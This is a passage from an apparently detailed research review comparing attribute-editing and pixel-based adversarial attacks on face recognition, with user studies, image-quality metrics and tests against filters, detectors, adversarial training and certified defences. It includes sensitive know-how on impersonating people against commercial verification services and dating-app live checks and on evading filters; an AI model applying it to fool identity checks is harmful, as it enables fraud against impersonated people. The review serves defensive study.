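Amazon recommends the strict threshold for law enforcement. Without scores, the new method was no better than the earlier one for some attributes. Transfer alone was also unreliable across datasets. In tests of the gender attributes, transfer succeeded on 24% to 48% of faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild at the default threshold, but on almost none from FairFace, a collection balanced by race and gender. With scores, the same version of the attack succeeded on 86% to 94% of faces from the two collections.

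The earlier attack was at some disadvantage because its inventors built it for the opposite aim, and Kim and colleagues had to swap its source and target pictures. They did not include a pixel-bounded attack, which would make little sense here because a small pixel change cannot turn a man's face into a woman's. Their results therefore add nothing to the comparison between edits and pixel changes, but they show that the scores a service returns can help an attacker far more than transfer does. The researchers also registered generated versions of their own faces on several dating apps, and the apps' live checks matched the real person to the generated picture.

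## Human judgements and image-quality measurements

In the commercial transfer tests, SemanticAdv did best at the setting that changed the faces most, so how the pictures look to people matters when comparing it with pixel attacks. The attacker needs a picture that passes for an ordinary photograph and still shows the same person. A picture can meet either requirement without the other, since a flawless picture can show a different person and a blurry one can still be recognisable.

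### Two-second comparisons

Qiu and colleagues recruited 77 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge pictures from the experiment on commercial services. In each trial, a participant saw an original photograph and its adversarial version, in random order, for two seconds, then chose the more reasonable-looking one with no time limit. Each participant did at most 50 trials. Five people judged each adversarial picture, giving 2,620 judgements in total.

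| Attack | Generation threshold | Trials in which people chose the adversarial picture |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 0.30 | 39.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.30 | 30.3% |
| SemanticAdv | 1.24 | 45.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.24 | not reported |

Viewers who cannot tell the two pictures apart will guess and pick the adversarial one half the time. If viewers reject every picture in which they notice a flaw and guess on the rest, then they noticed a flaw in about 22% of the SemanticAdv pictures at the strict setting, 39% of the Carlini-Wagner pictures, and 9% of the SemanticAdv pictures at the looser setting.

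This model is crude because it doesn't account for edits that improve a photograph. Suppose viewers preferred the edited face in 10% of trials, chose the original in another 10% because they spotted a flaw in the edit, and guessed in the rest. They would choose each picture 50% of the time, even though they could tell the two apart in 20% of trials.

The gap between SemanticAdv and Carlini-Wagner at a threshold of 0.30 is 8.9 points. Even if each attack received only half of the 2,620 judgements, the margin of error on that gap would be about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But to reach 0.30, Carlini-Wagner has to change the pixels so much that the changes become visible. At 1.24 it could stop much earlier, and people might have found its pictures at least as convincing as SemanticAdv's. The participants also didn't judge MI-FGSM or M-DI²-FGSM, the pixel-bounded attacks that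 came closest to SemanticAdv on the commercial services.

SemanticAdv's more natural images, made at 1.24, were much less successful against the commercial services, so 39.1% is the figure to compare with its best transfer results. Someone checking an identity photograph can also look for longer than two seconds and would probably notice more.

Qiu and colleagues did not ask whether the two pictures showed the same person, so an attack could have scored 50% even if it had turned every face into a realistic face of someone else.

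### Measured quality

Researchers also compare pictures with automatic measures, three of which appear in tests of SemanticAdv:

- **Mean squared error** is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels of the original and the adversarial picture. Lower is better.
- **Structural similarity (SSIM)** compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches in the two pictures. Identical pictures score 1.
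- **Fréchet inception distance (FID)** compares two whole collections. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of features, and FID measures how far the features of one collection differ from those of the other in their averages and spreads. Lower is better.

Jia and colleagues, who introduced Adv-Attribute, measured FID and squared error on FFHQ and CelebA-HQ:

| Attack | FID, FFHQ | FID, CelebA-HQ | Squared error, FFHQ | Squared error, CelebA-HQ |
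|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 113.6 | 94.4 | 75.5 | 78.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 118.0 | 97.8 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 123.3 | 112.6 | 99.9 | 96.6 |
| SemanticAdv | 138.2 | 127.3 | 96.0 | 97.1 |
| Adv-Attribute | 74.9 | 68.5 | 69.6 | 70.4 |

SemanticAdv changed the pixels about as much as MI-FGSM and Carlini-Wagner did, but it had a worse FID than all three pixel attacks on both datasets. Adv-Attribute had the best FID, so face editors do not always score poorly. Its generator, StyleGAN, produces much better faces than StarGAN.

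The absolute values of these FID scores mean little. Jia and colleagues used 1,000 pairs made from only 100 source faces, and FID tends to be too high on small samples because calculating it requires estimating the spread of about 2,000 features. The ranking of the attacks is more reliable because they all started from the same faces.

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* gives a more favourable picture of SemanticAdv. Khedr, Xiong and He compared 2,000 originals with 2,000 adversarial pictures for each attack:

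| Attack | Squared error, made with FaceNet | SSIM, made with FaceNet | SSIM, made with ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.026 | 0.715 | 0.700 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.028 | 0.718 | 0.705 |
| SemanticAdv | 0.023 | 0.813 | 0.813 |
| SAA-StarGAN, top attribute by cosine | 0.022 | 0.822 | 0.821 |
| SAA-StarGAN, top attribute by probability | 0.015 | 0.854 | 0.846 |
| SAA-StarGAN, top two attributes by cosine | 0.040 | 0.729 | 0.735 |

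By these measurements, SemanticAdv's images stay closer to the originals than PGD's do, and SAA-StarGAN loses most of that advantage when it edits a second attribute. Khedr and colleagues stopped at two attributes because some images with more than two edited no longer looked realistic.

The reported squared errors do not fit the attack settings. PGD could change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, which limits its squared error to about 0.001 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or 0.004 if they run from −1 to 1, but the table lists 0.026 for PGD. Two other attacks, which put a sticker or a mask on the face, have SSIM scores below 0.01. They cover only 20 to 30% of the face, and since unchanged patches score 1, the average should be far higher. Perhaps the originals and the adversarial pictures were cropped differently. If the mismatch affected every attack equally, the ranking could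 still be right, but the table is weak evidence that SemanticAdv's pictures are better than PGD's.

Even a sound SSIM or squared error measures closeness to the original, not realism. A perfectly drawn pair of glasses makes both scores worse.

### Why viewers and FID can disagree

People preferred SemanticAdv's pictures to Carlini-Wagner's, while FID ranks the two attacks the other way round. Both results can be right, because a viewer judges one picture and FID judges a collection. For a single feature with average $\mu_1$ and spread $\sigma_1$ in the originals, and $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$ in the adversarial pictures, FID is

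$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2.$$

Suppose one of the features used to compute the FID responds to glasses and averages 1 in the original images. An attack that adds glasses to every face might raise that average to 4 without changing the spread. This would add 9 to the FID, even if every edited image could pass for a real photograph. A viewer who sees one face at a time would have no reason to judge the glasses unrealistic.

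StarGAN also redraws the whole picture. If it slightly softens skin and hair in every face, the whole collection's features shift in the same direction, though the softening may be hard to see in two seconds. The effect should be larger on FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, whose photographs have more fine detail to lose than the 112-by-112 pictures Qiu and colleagues used.

The two tests also used different images. Jia and colleagues ran SemanticAdv themselves, on other faces and against other networks, and may have produced worse images than Qiu and colleagues, who invented it. The user study better indicates whether a viewer would notice something wrong, but only for images as good as those Qiu and colleagues made.

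### Artefacts in the attribute-vector attacks

Joshi and colleagues judged the blur in the cascades' images and the sharpness of AttGAN's by eye. In the supplement to *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, they show faces from another attack, which distorts the image's geometry. They reject these faces as not semantically valid, although the gender classifier misclassified them. They report no test in which viewers judged whether their own images were semantically valid.

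Joshi and colleagues infer that neural networks are "immune to significant changes in the semantic domain" from a few badly distorted faces that the classifier still labelled correctly. They also ask whether requiring naturalness might be a strong defence. A few examples can't support the claim of immunity, especially when the best version of the attack succeeded on 99% of faces. The examples do show that a badly distorted face doesn't always fool the classifier, so distortion alone is unlikely to explain that success rate.

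An attack's success rate doesn't show how many of the successful pictures look natural. If viewers accepted 60% of all the edited faces as natural, an attack with a 99% success rate would have produced a natural-looking adversarial picture for 59 or 60% of faces. If they accepted 20%, the figure would be about 20%.

### Whether the face still shows the same person

Qiu and colleagues call their 17 attributes identity-preserving. Khedr and colleagues write that viewers can easily identify the people in their edited faces, and Jia and colleagues write that StyleGAN's attribute edits do not change identity. All three groups rely on their own impression of the pictures. Without asking viewers, Jia and colleagues also expect SemanticAdv to produce a visibly different person if it edits several attributes at once.

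Shapira and colleagues did ask, using pictures from their StyleGAN3 attack, BoundStyle, and from the diffusion attack DiffPrivate. They showed 30 pairs of faces to each of 181 volunteers, who answered "same" or "different". Twenty pairs showed the same person in two photographs, of which one might be an edited version, and ten showed different people. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that the volunteers matched. Beside it is the average for the seven face-recognition networks under full-access attack, weighted by the number of pairs in each of the two photo collections:

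| Edit | Size cap | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 85% | 99% |
| BoundStyle | 1 | 65% | 88% |
| BoundStyle | 1.5 | 57% | 80% |
| BoundStyle | 2 | 48% | 68% |
| BoundStyle | 3 | 33% | 42% |
| DiffPrivate | 2 | 70% | 85% |
| DiffPrivate | 3 | 67% | 76% |
| DiffPrivate | 4 | 55% | 56% |
| DiffPrivate | 5 | 55% | 34% |
| DiffPrivate | 6 | 47% | 27% |

BoundStyle misled people more than the networks at every edit size. People started from a lower score, but even the smallest edits lowered their score by 20 points and the networks' by only 11. At the largest size, two thirds of the answers were that the edited face belonged to somebody else. Shapira and colleagues describe the largest edits as stress tests rather than realistic attacks.

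Dodging success rates can seriously overstate how well an attack works. Researchers count a success whenever a network fails to match two pictures, but the network has hardly made a mistake if a person would not match them either. At BoundStyle's largest size, the networks failed to match 58% of pairs, while people matched only 33%. The share of pairs that a person would match and a network would not is therefore at most 33%, and would be zero if the networks matched every pair that people did.

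The gap is clearer for DiffPrivate's largest edits, where people matched 47% of pairs and the networks 27%. The networks therefore missed at least 20% of all pairs that a person would have matched. DiffPrivate appears to add pixel noise, which may explain why it fooled the networks more than it fooled people.

The comparison is limited because the networks used a threshold that wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in 100, while each volunteer chose how cautious to be. Cautious people answer "different" more often. The volunteers were also a convenience sample, and people who already know a face might be better at recognising it after an edit.

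These percentages do not apply to StarGAN or AttGAN. BoundStyle can move StyleGAN3's latent code in any direction, and its most common changes included ageing, head pose, nose shape and face width. SemanticAdv must stay between the original and one named edit, which probably alters identity less. A cap of 2 on a StyleGAN3 code has no equivalent in StarGAN. The StarGAN dodging tests also compared each edited picture with its own original, which is easier for a person to match than two separate photographs.

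The results undermine the assumption that an edit preserves identity if it looks natural or has a harmless name. Volunteers could test StarGAN or AttGAN edits in the same way, by comparing each edited face with a second photograph of the original person. For impersonation, they should also see a photograph of the target. If volunteers also think the edited face looks like the target, the attacker has made a lookalike, and the network's output is understandable.

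## Tests against defences

Most defences for image networks are designed to stop small pixel changes, so attribute edits might get past them. Qiu and colleagues concluded that SemanticAdv evades defences more easily than pixel attacks do, but in their tests of filters and a detector, its results differed little from those of the Carlini-Wagner pixel attack. In a larger test by Jia and colleagues on hardened networks, SemanticAdv succeeded less often than PGD.

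### Image filters

A filter is meant to erase the attacker's changes by slightly altering every picture before it reaches the network. Qiu and colleagues tried three filters: JPEG compression, which discards fine detail; a blur that mixes each pixel with its eight neighbours; and feature squeezing, which reduces the 256 brightness levels of each colour to 16.

Filters such as the blur in these tests should weaken attacks that rely on fine noise more than attacks that make broad changes. If an attack raises and lowers alternate pixels by 5 levels in a chessboard pattern, the blur reduces the pattern's strength to about 0.05 levels. If an edit makes a whole cheek 5 levels paler, the blur affects that change only at the cheek's edge.

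At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, SemanticAdv and Carlini-Wagner both kept high success rates against all three filters. At one in 10,000, SemanticAdv did slightly better, which may be due to how successes were counted. If a face counts as a success when any of its 17 edited pictures works, SemanticAdv has 17 chances to survive the filter, compared with one for Carlini-Wagner.

These tests used the same distance threshold to generate pictures and to test them, so an attacker who aimed for a lower distance would probably lose fewer pictures. An attacker who knows about the filter can do better still. A blur is a fixed weighted average, so the attacker can place it between the generator and the verification network and search for a picture that works after blurring.

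### Detecting adversarial pictures

Qiu and colleagues also tested AMI (Attacks Meet Interpretability), a 2018 detector that relies on facial attributes. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), AMI finds the neurons that respond to features people can name, such as eyes, nose and mouth. It then makes a copy of the network in which these neurons respond more strongly and the others more weakly. If the original and the copy classify a picture differently, AMI flags it, on the theory that a correct answer should rest on features that people understand.

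Face verification compares embeddings, so Qiu and colleagues measured how similar the two copies' embeddings of each picture were. With the cutoff set so that AMI wrongly flagged 10% of clean pictures, it flagged 8% of the SemanticAdv pictures and 12% of the Carlini-Wagner pictures. Random flagging would catch 10% of each, so AMI was practically useless against both attacks. The four-point gap is not evidence that attribute edits are harder to detect.

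The set-up may have contributed to the failure. Qiu and colleagues built the detector on a VGG network but attacked ResNets. If they tested the detector on pictures made against a ResNet, the VGG network may have classified them correctly, and its two copies would then be expected to give the same output.

AMI is also vulnerable to ordinary pixel attacks. *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) reports that AMI detected 0% of untargeted attacks, even those not designed to evade the detector. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) objects that Carlini counted only missed attacks, and reports that AMI still works against his attack with different settings. But it also finds that AMI is very sensitive to those settings, which a defender has to choose before knowing what the attack will be.

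A later detector did much better. Deb, Liu and Jain (2020), in *FaceGuard*, trained three networks together: a generator that adds varied adversarial noise to faces, a detector that learns to recognise the results, and a purifier that tries to remove the noise. They then tested the system on six attacks that it had not seen in training, including SemanticAdv. The aim of every attack was dodging, and without a defence the ArcFace network still matched the following shares of same-person pairs:

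| Attack | Pairs still matched | Structural similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| SemanticAdv | 70% | 0.71 |
| FGSM | 26% | 0.83 |
| PGD | 5% | 0.89 |

Of these three attacks, SemanticAdv changed the pictures most but fooled the network least. In the SAA-StarGAN study, its dodging attacks succeeded at least 99.8% of the time with full access to the target network, so Deb and colleagues probably used weaker settings or did not optimise the attack against the network they tested.

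The detector correctly classified 99.8% of pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild and 98.7% of those from CelebA, averaged over the six attacks. If that average weights the attacks equally, its accuracy on SemanticAdv alone was at least 98.9% on Labeled Faces in the Wild and at least 92% on CelebA. The purifier raised ArcFace's average match rate under attack from 34% to 77%.

SemanticAdv's pictures are detectable, at least when the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector. It is less clear why the detector catches them, since it was trained on faces with added noise. StarGAN redraws the whole picture and probably leaves traces that a harmless edit would also contain. Shapira and colleagues raise a related objection to detectors of synthetic images. Because many people use beauty filters, they argue, a system that rejects every edited face would turn away many legitimate users.

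### Adversarial training on pixel attacks

Adversarial training changes the network itself. During training, an attack alters each photograph $x$ as harmfully as it can within a limit $\epsilon$, and the network learns to give the right answer $y$ anyway:

$$\min_\theta\ \text{average over }(x,y)\text{ of}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\bigr),$$

where $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\delta$ the change to the pixels and $\ell$ the loss. This usually costs some accuracy on ordinary pictures. When Deb and colleagues trained FaceNet on FGSM pictures, its accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild fell from 99.1% to 98.3%.

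Qiu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell ten celebrities apart. They hardened it with PGD pictures that differed from the originals by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel, then tested it with a longer PGD attack under the same limit. The hardened network identified 86.7% of unedited photographs, 46.7% of PGD pictures and 10% of SemanticAdv pictures. An unhardened network identified 93.3% of unedited photographs and no SemanticAdv pictures.

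These percentages are consistent with a test set of just 30 photographs, in which case the hardened network got 14 PGD pictures and 3 SemanticAdv pictures right. The gap is probably real, but its 95% interval runs from about 16 to 58 percentage points. It is also unsurprising, because the network was trained against changes of up to 8 levels, a limit that applied to PGD but not to SemanticAdv. PGD with a much looser limit would presumably also have left few correct answers.

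Jia and colleagues ran a larger test with the opposite result. They used two hardened face-verification networks, one trained on PGD pictures (PGD-AT) and one trained with TRADES, a variant that balances robustness against ordinary accuracy. The attacker made pictures against two ordinary networks and hoped that they would transfer. The ranges cover three choices of ordinary networks and 1,000 pairs of people from each of two photo collections:

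| Attack | Impersonation success on PGD-AT | Impersonation success on TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20–26% | 7–8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 19–28% | 3–11% |
| PGD | 30–42% | 16–23% |
| MI-FGSM | 33–44% | 15–24% |
| SemanticAdv | 12–16% | 4% |
| Adv-Attribute | 53–63% | 26–34% |

The results for PGD-AT are odd, because hardening should make pixel attacks less successful. When Jia and colleagues tested FGSM, it succeeded on at most 5% of faces against ordinary networks but on 20% to 26% against PGD-AT. The acceptance threshold for PGD-AT may have been so loose that the network matched many strangers without any attack.

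SemanticAdv's results also fit this explanation. On FFHQ, its success rate against PGD-AT was 12.3%, 12.3% or 12.4%, depending on which ordinary networks the attacker used. If the attack caused most of the matches, the choice of networks should have made more difference. Running the unedited faces through PGD-AT would show how many it already accepts as the target person.

The pixel attacks again used a limit of 0.3, whose scale is unclear. It may be far above the 8 levels that Qiu and colleagues allowed, so this test is weak evidence of how well a hardened network resists small changes.

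The two experiments are compatible because they tested different kinds of attack. In Qiu and colleagues' test, the attacker searched with full access to the hardened network, which had to choose among ten names. Their result suggests that training on small pixel changes gives little protection against an attacker in that position. Jia and colleagues' attacker had no access to the hardened networks and had to pass as a chosen person. Adv-Attribute did much better than the pixel attacks on these networks, but it had also done much better on ordinary ones. This is evidence against the idea that attribute edits fool hardened networks because they are attribute edits.

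### Certificates for small changes

Tests against known attacks can't rule out a better one. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change smaller than a certain size, called the certified radius, can alter the network's prediction for a given picture.

One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the picture and returns the answer that the network gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer provably has a share of at least $p$, the certified radius in the $L_2$ norm is

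$$R=\sigma\,z(p),$$

where $z(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. With noise of 50 brightness levels and a share of 84%, $z$ is about 1 and the radius is 50. A small change to the picture can only slightly alter the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority.

*Adversarial Image Translation*, by Kakizaki and Yoshida, compares such radii with the size of attribute edits. Unlike in SemanticAdv, the attacker trains a new generator for each person they want to impersonate. Training uses StarGAN's objectives for realism, attributes and reconstruction, plus a fourth that rewards the generator when the face-recognition network classifies its output as the target person. The trained generator then edits a photograph in one pass, without a search.

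The attacks targeted a VGG16 and a ResNet50 that identified either 10 or 100 people from CelebA, and changed hair colour, makeup or glasses. With full access to the target network, average success ranged from about 80% to 98%, depending on the network and edit, though it was only 50% for one target person. Between 22% and 38% of attacks made for one network also worked on the other. This rate rose to between 69% and 89% when the attacker trained a copy of the target network on its outputs. Crowd workers compared 100 of the edited faces with the originals, and in 76.6% of their answers they said both showed the same person.

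All the certified radii for these networks were below 630. The experiment could hardly have given larger ones. Kakizaki and Yoshida used 1,000 noisy copies and a confidence level of 99.9%, so even if every copy received the same answer, the provable share was only 99.3%. With their strongest noise, 255 levels, the largest possible radius was

$$255\times2.46\approx628.$$

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the largest radius, 628, allows a change of only about 1.6 levels per value when spread evenly. If glasses cover 3% of the picture and change it by 170 levels, the $L_2$ distance is about 11,400, or 18 times that radius. Using 100,000 noisy copies would raise the largest radius to only about 970.

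Kakizaki and Yoshida's own distances are less reliable. They report 14,739 for hair colour on one network, which is plausible, but about 3.6 million for glasses and 461 million for makeup. Changing an all-black image of this size to all white gives a distance of only about 99,000, so the last two figures must be wrong. Their general conclusion, that the edits lie far outside the certified radius, is still very likely right.

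The certificate doesn't cover changes as large as these edits, so, as Kakizaki and Yoshida acknowledge, their result doesn't break it. The smoothed network may still recognise an edited face outside the radius, and comparing distances doesn't test whether it does.

A certificate can also be expressed in terms of facial attributes. Pérez and colleagues extend randomised smoothing to StyleGAN's attribute directions to certify how far properties such as age, pose and smile can vary together without changing the network's answer. This is closer to what a defender wants to know, but it covers only faces that this generator can produce by moving along five directions, which excludes SemanticAdv's mixtures of feature maps.

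*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) calculates provable bounds for the images a generator produces along a straight line between two encodings. These bounds would cover an attack that mixes the old and new attribute values with a single number, but that attack almost never worked against face verification. They would not cover the successful version, which searches hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

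### StyleAT: training on edited faces

Shapira and colleagues developed StyleAT, a defence that applies adversarial training to face edits. The main obstacle is time, because training requires a new attack on every photograph in every round. Their attack, BoundStyle, takes about 8 seconds per picture, compared with 79 for the diffusion attack DiffPrivate. The first 3 of BoundStyle's usual 30 steps reduced a ResNet's accuracy at the largest edit size from 99% to 51%, and the remaining steps only reduced it to 40%.

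StyleAT therefore uses the three-step version to fine-tune an existing face-recognition network. For each pair of photographs of the same person, it prepares three versions of one photograph: the original, a BoundStyle edit, and the same edit with PGD noise of up to 24 levels on top. The network learns from each version with a triplet loss like FaceNet's,

$$\max\bigl(0,\;s_{\text{stranger}}-s_{\text{same}}+\mu\bigr),$$

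where $s_{\text{same}}$ is the version's similarity to the person's other photograph, $s_{\text{stranger}}$ its similarity to the most similar stranger in the batch, and $\mu$ a safety margin. If the similarities are 0.6 and 0.5 and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.1. The total loss is a weighted average over the three versions.

Shapira and colleagues trained a ResNet and a RepVGG, another convolutional network, on 52,269 pairs from MS-Celeb-1M. Each run took about four days on eight graphics cards. They tested the networks on 216 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and 156 from VGG-Face. The table gives robust accuracy, the share of same-person pairs that the network still matches under a full-access dodging attack, before and after StyleAT:

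| Network and photographs | BoundStyle, cap 2 | BoundStyle, cap 3 | DiffPrivate, cap 4 | DiffPrivate, cap 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, LFW | 70.8% → 84.3% | 39.5% → 50.7% | 71.8% → 86.6% | 33.8% → 47.2% |
| RepVGG, LFW | 69.4% → 84.7% | 40.5% → 54.3% | 72.7% → 92.6% | 38.0% → 50.0% |
| ResNet, VGG-Face | 59.6% → 65.4% | 34.6% → 35.3% | 30.3% → 41.9% | 17.4% → 18.1% |
| RepVGG, VGG-Face | 60.3% → 69.9% | 32.0% → 35.7% | 32.3% → 43.2% | 17.4% → 20.6% |

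Accuracy on unedited pairs stayed at 99% or higher. StyleAT's gains on LFW are substantial and extend to DiffPrivate, which the networks were not trained on. The gains on VGG-Face are smaller, and the 95% intervals with and without StyleAT overlap throughout. At the largest edit sizes, the VGG-Face gains nearly vanish, but this matters less because people often fail to match such faces too.

StyleAT looks much stronger against an attacker who doesn't know about it. When Shapira and colleagues made DiffPrivate pictures against the undefended RepVGG, at cap 6 on LFW, the StyleAT version still matched 88.9% of the pairs. When the same attack had full access to the StyleAT version, the figure fell to 50.0%. The largest gains in the paper, 33 points against BoundStyle and 51 against DiffPrivate, come from tests where the attacker didn't know about the defence.

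Defences built for other attacks gave mixed results. Training on adversarial patches helped against DiffPrivate but lowered accuracy against BoundStyle by up to 6 points. DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with a diffusion model, raised accuracy by up to 37 points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6 points against BoundStyle.

The StyleAT evaluation covered only dodging attacks made with BoundStyle and DiffPrivate. Neither uses StarGAN, AttGAN or Fader Networks, so StyleAT's effect on SemanticAdv is unknown. Training on BoundStyle edits might help, because they include some of the same visible changes, such as ageing, but it might not cover the image changes produced by SemanticAdv's unusual feature mixtures.

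### What a JPEG filter reveals about an attack

Shapira and colleagues also use filters to check what makes an attack work. JPEG compression removes fine detail but leaves glasses, wrinkles and the shape of a face intact. They argue that if an attack stops working after compression, it was relying on hidden pixel noise rather than the visible edit.

BoundStyle and DiffPrivate are quite different by this test. On the ResNet, JPEG and similar filters raised robust accuracy by at most 6 points against BoundStyle, but by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate. Similarly, adding pixel noise to StyleAT's training improved accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points, but changed accuracy against BoundStyle by only about 1 point in either direction.

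The filter test has a weakness, because a picture that only just fools the network may stop fooling it after any small disturbance. In the main experiments, DiffPrivate stopped as soon as it had fooled the network. BoundStyle's published procedure has no such stopping rule, so its pictures may have fooled the network by a wider margin. This could explain part of the difference, but the noise training and the fine detail in DiffPrivate's changes still make hidden noise the most likely explanation.

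Surviving a filter is weaker evidence of how an attack works than being stopped by one. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the Carlini-Wagner attack, which changes only pixels, kept a high success rate at the looser threshold after all three filters. The filters were evidently too weak at that threshold to stop an attack that relies on pixel noise, so SemanticAdv's survival doesn't show that its success comes from the visible edit.

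A more informative test would compress SemanticAdv and Carlini-Wagner images by increasing amounts, starting with images at the same distance from the target person. If both attacks failed at about the same level of compression, SemanticAdv would probably be relying on fine noise in its feature maps. If only Carlini-Wagner failed, SemanticAdv would be relying on broader changes to the face. Those changes would still have to come from the search over feature maps, since the plain edits almost never fooled the network.
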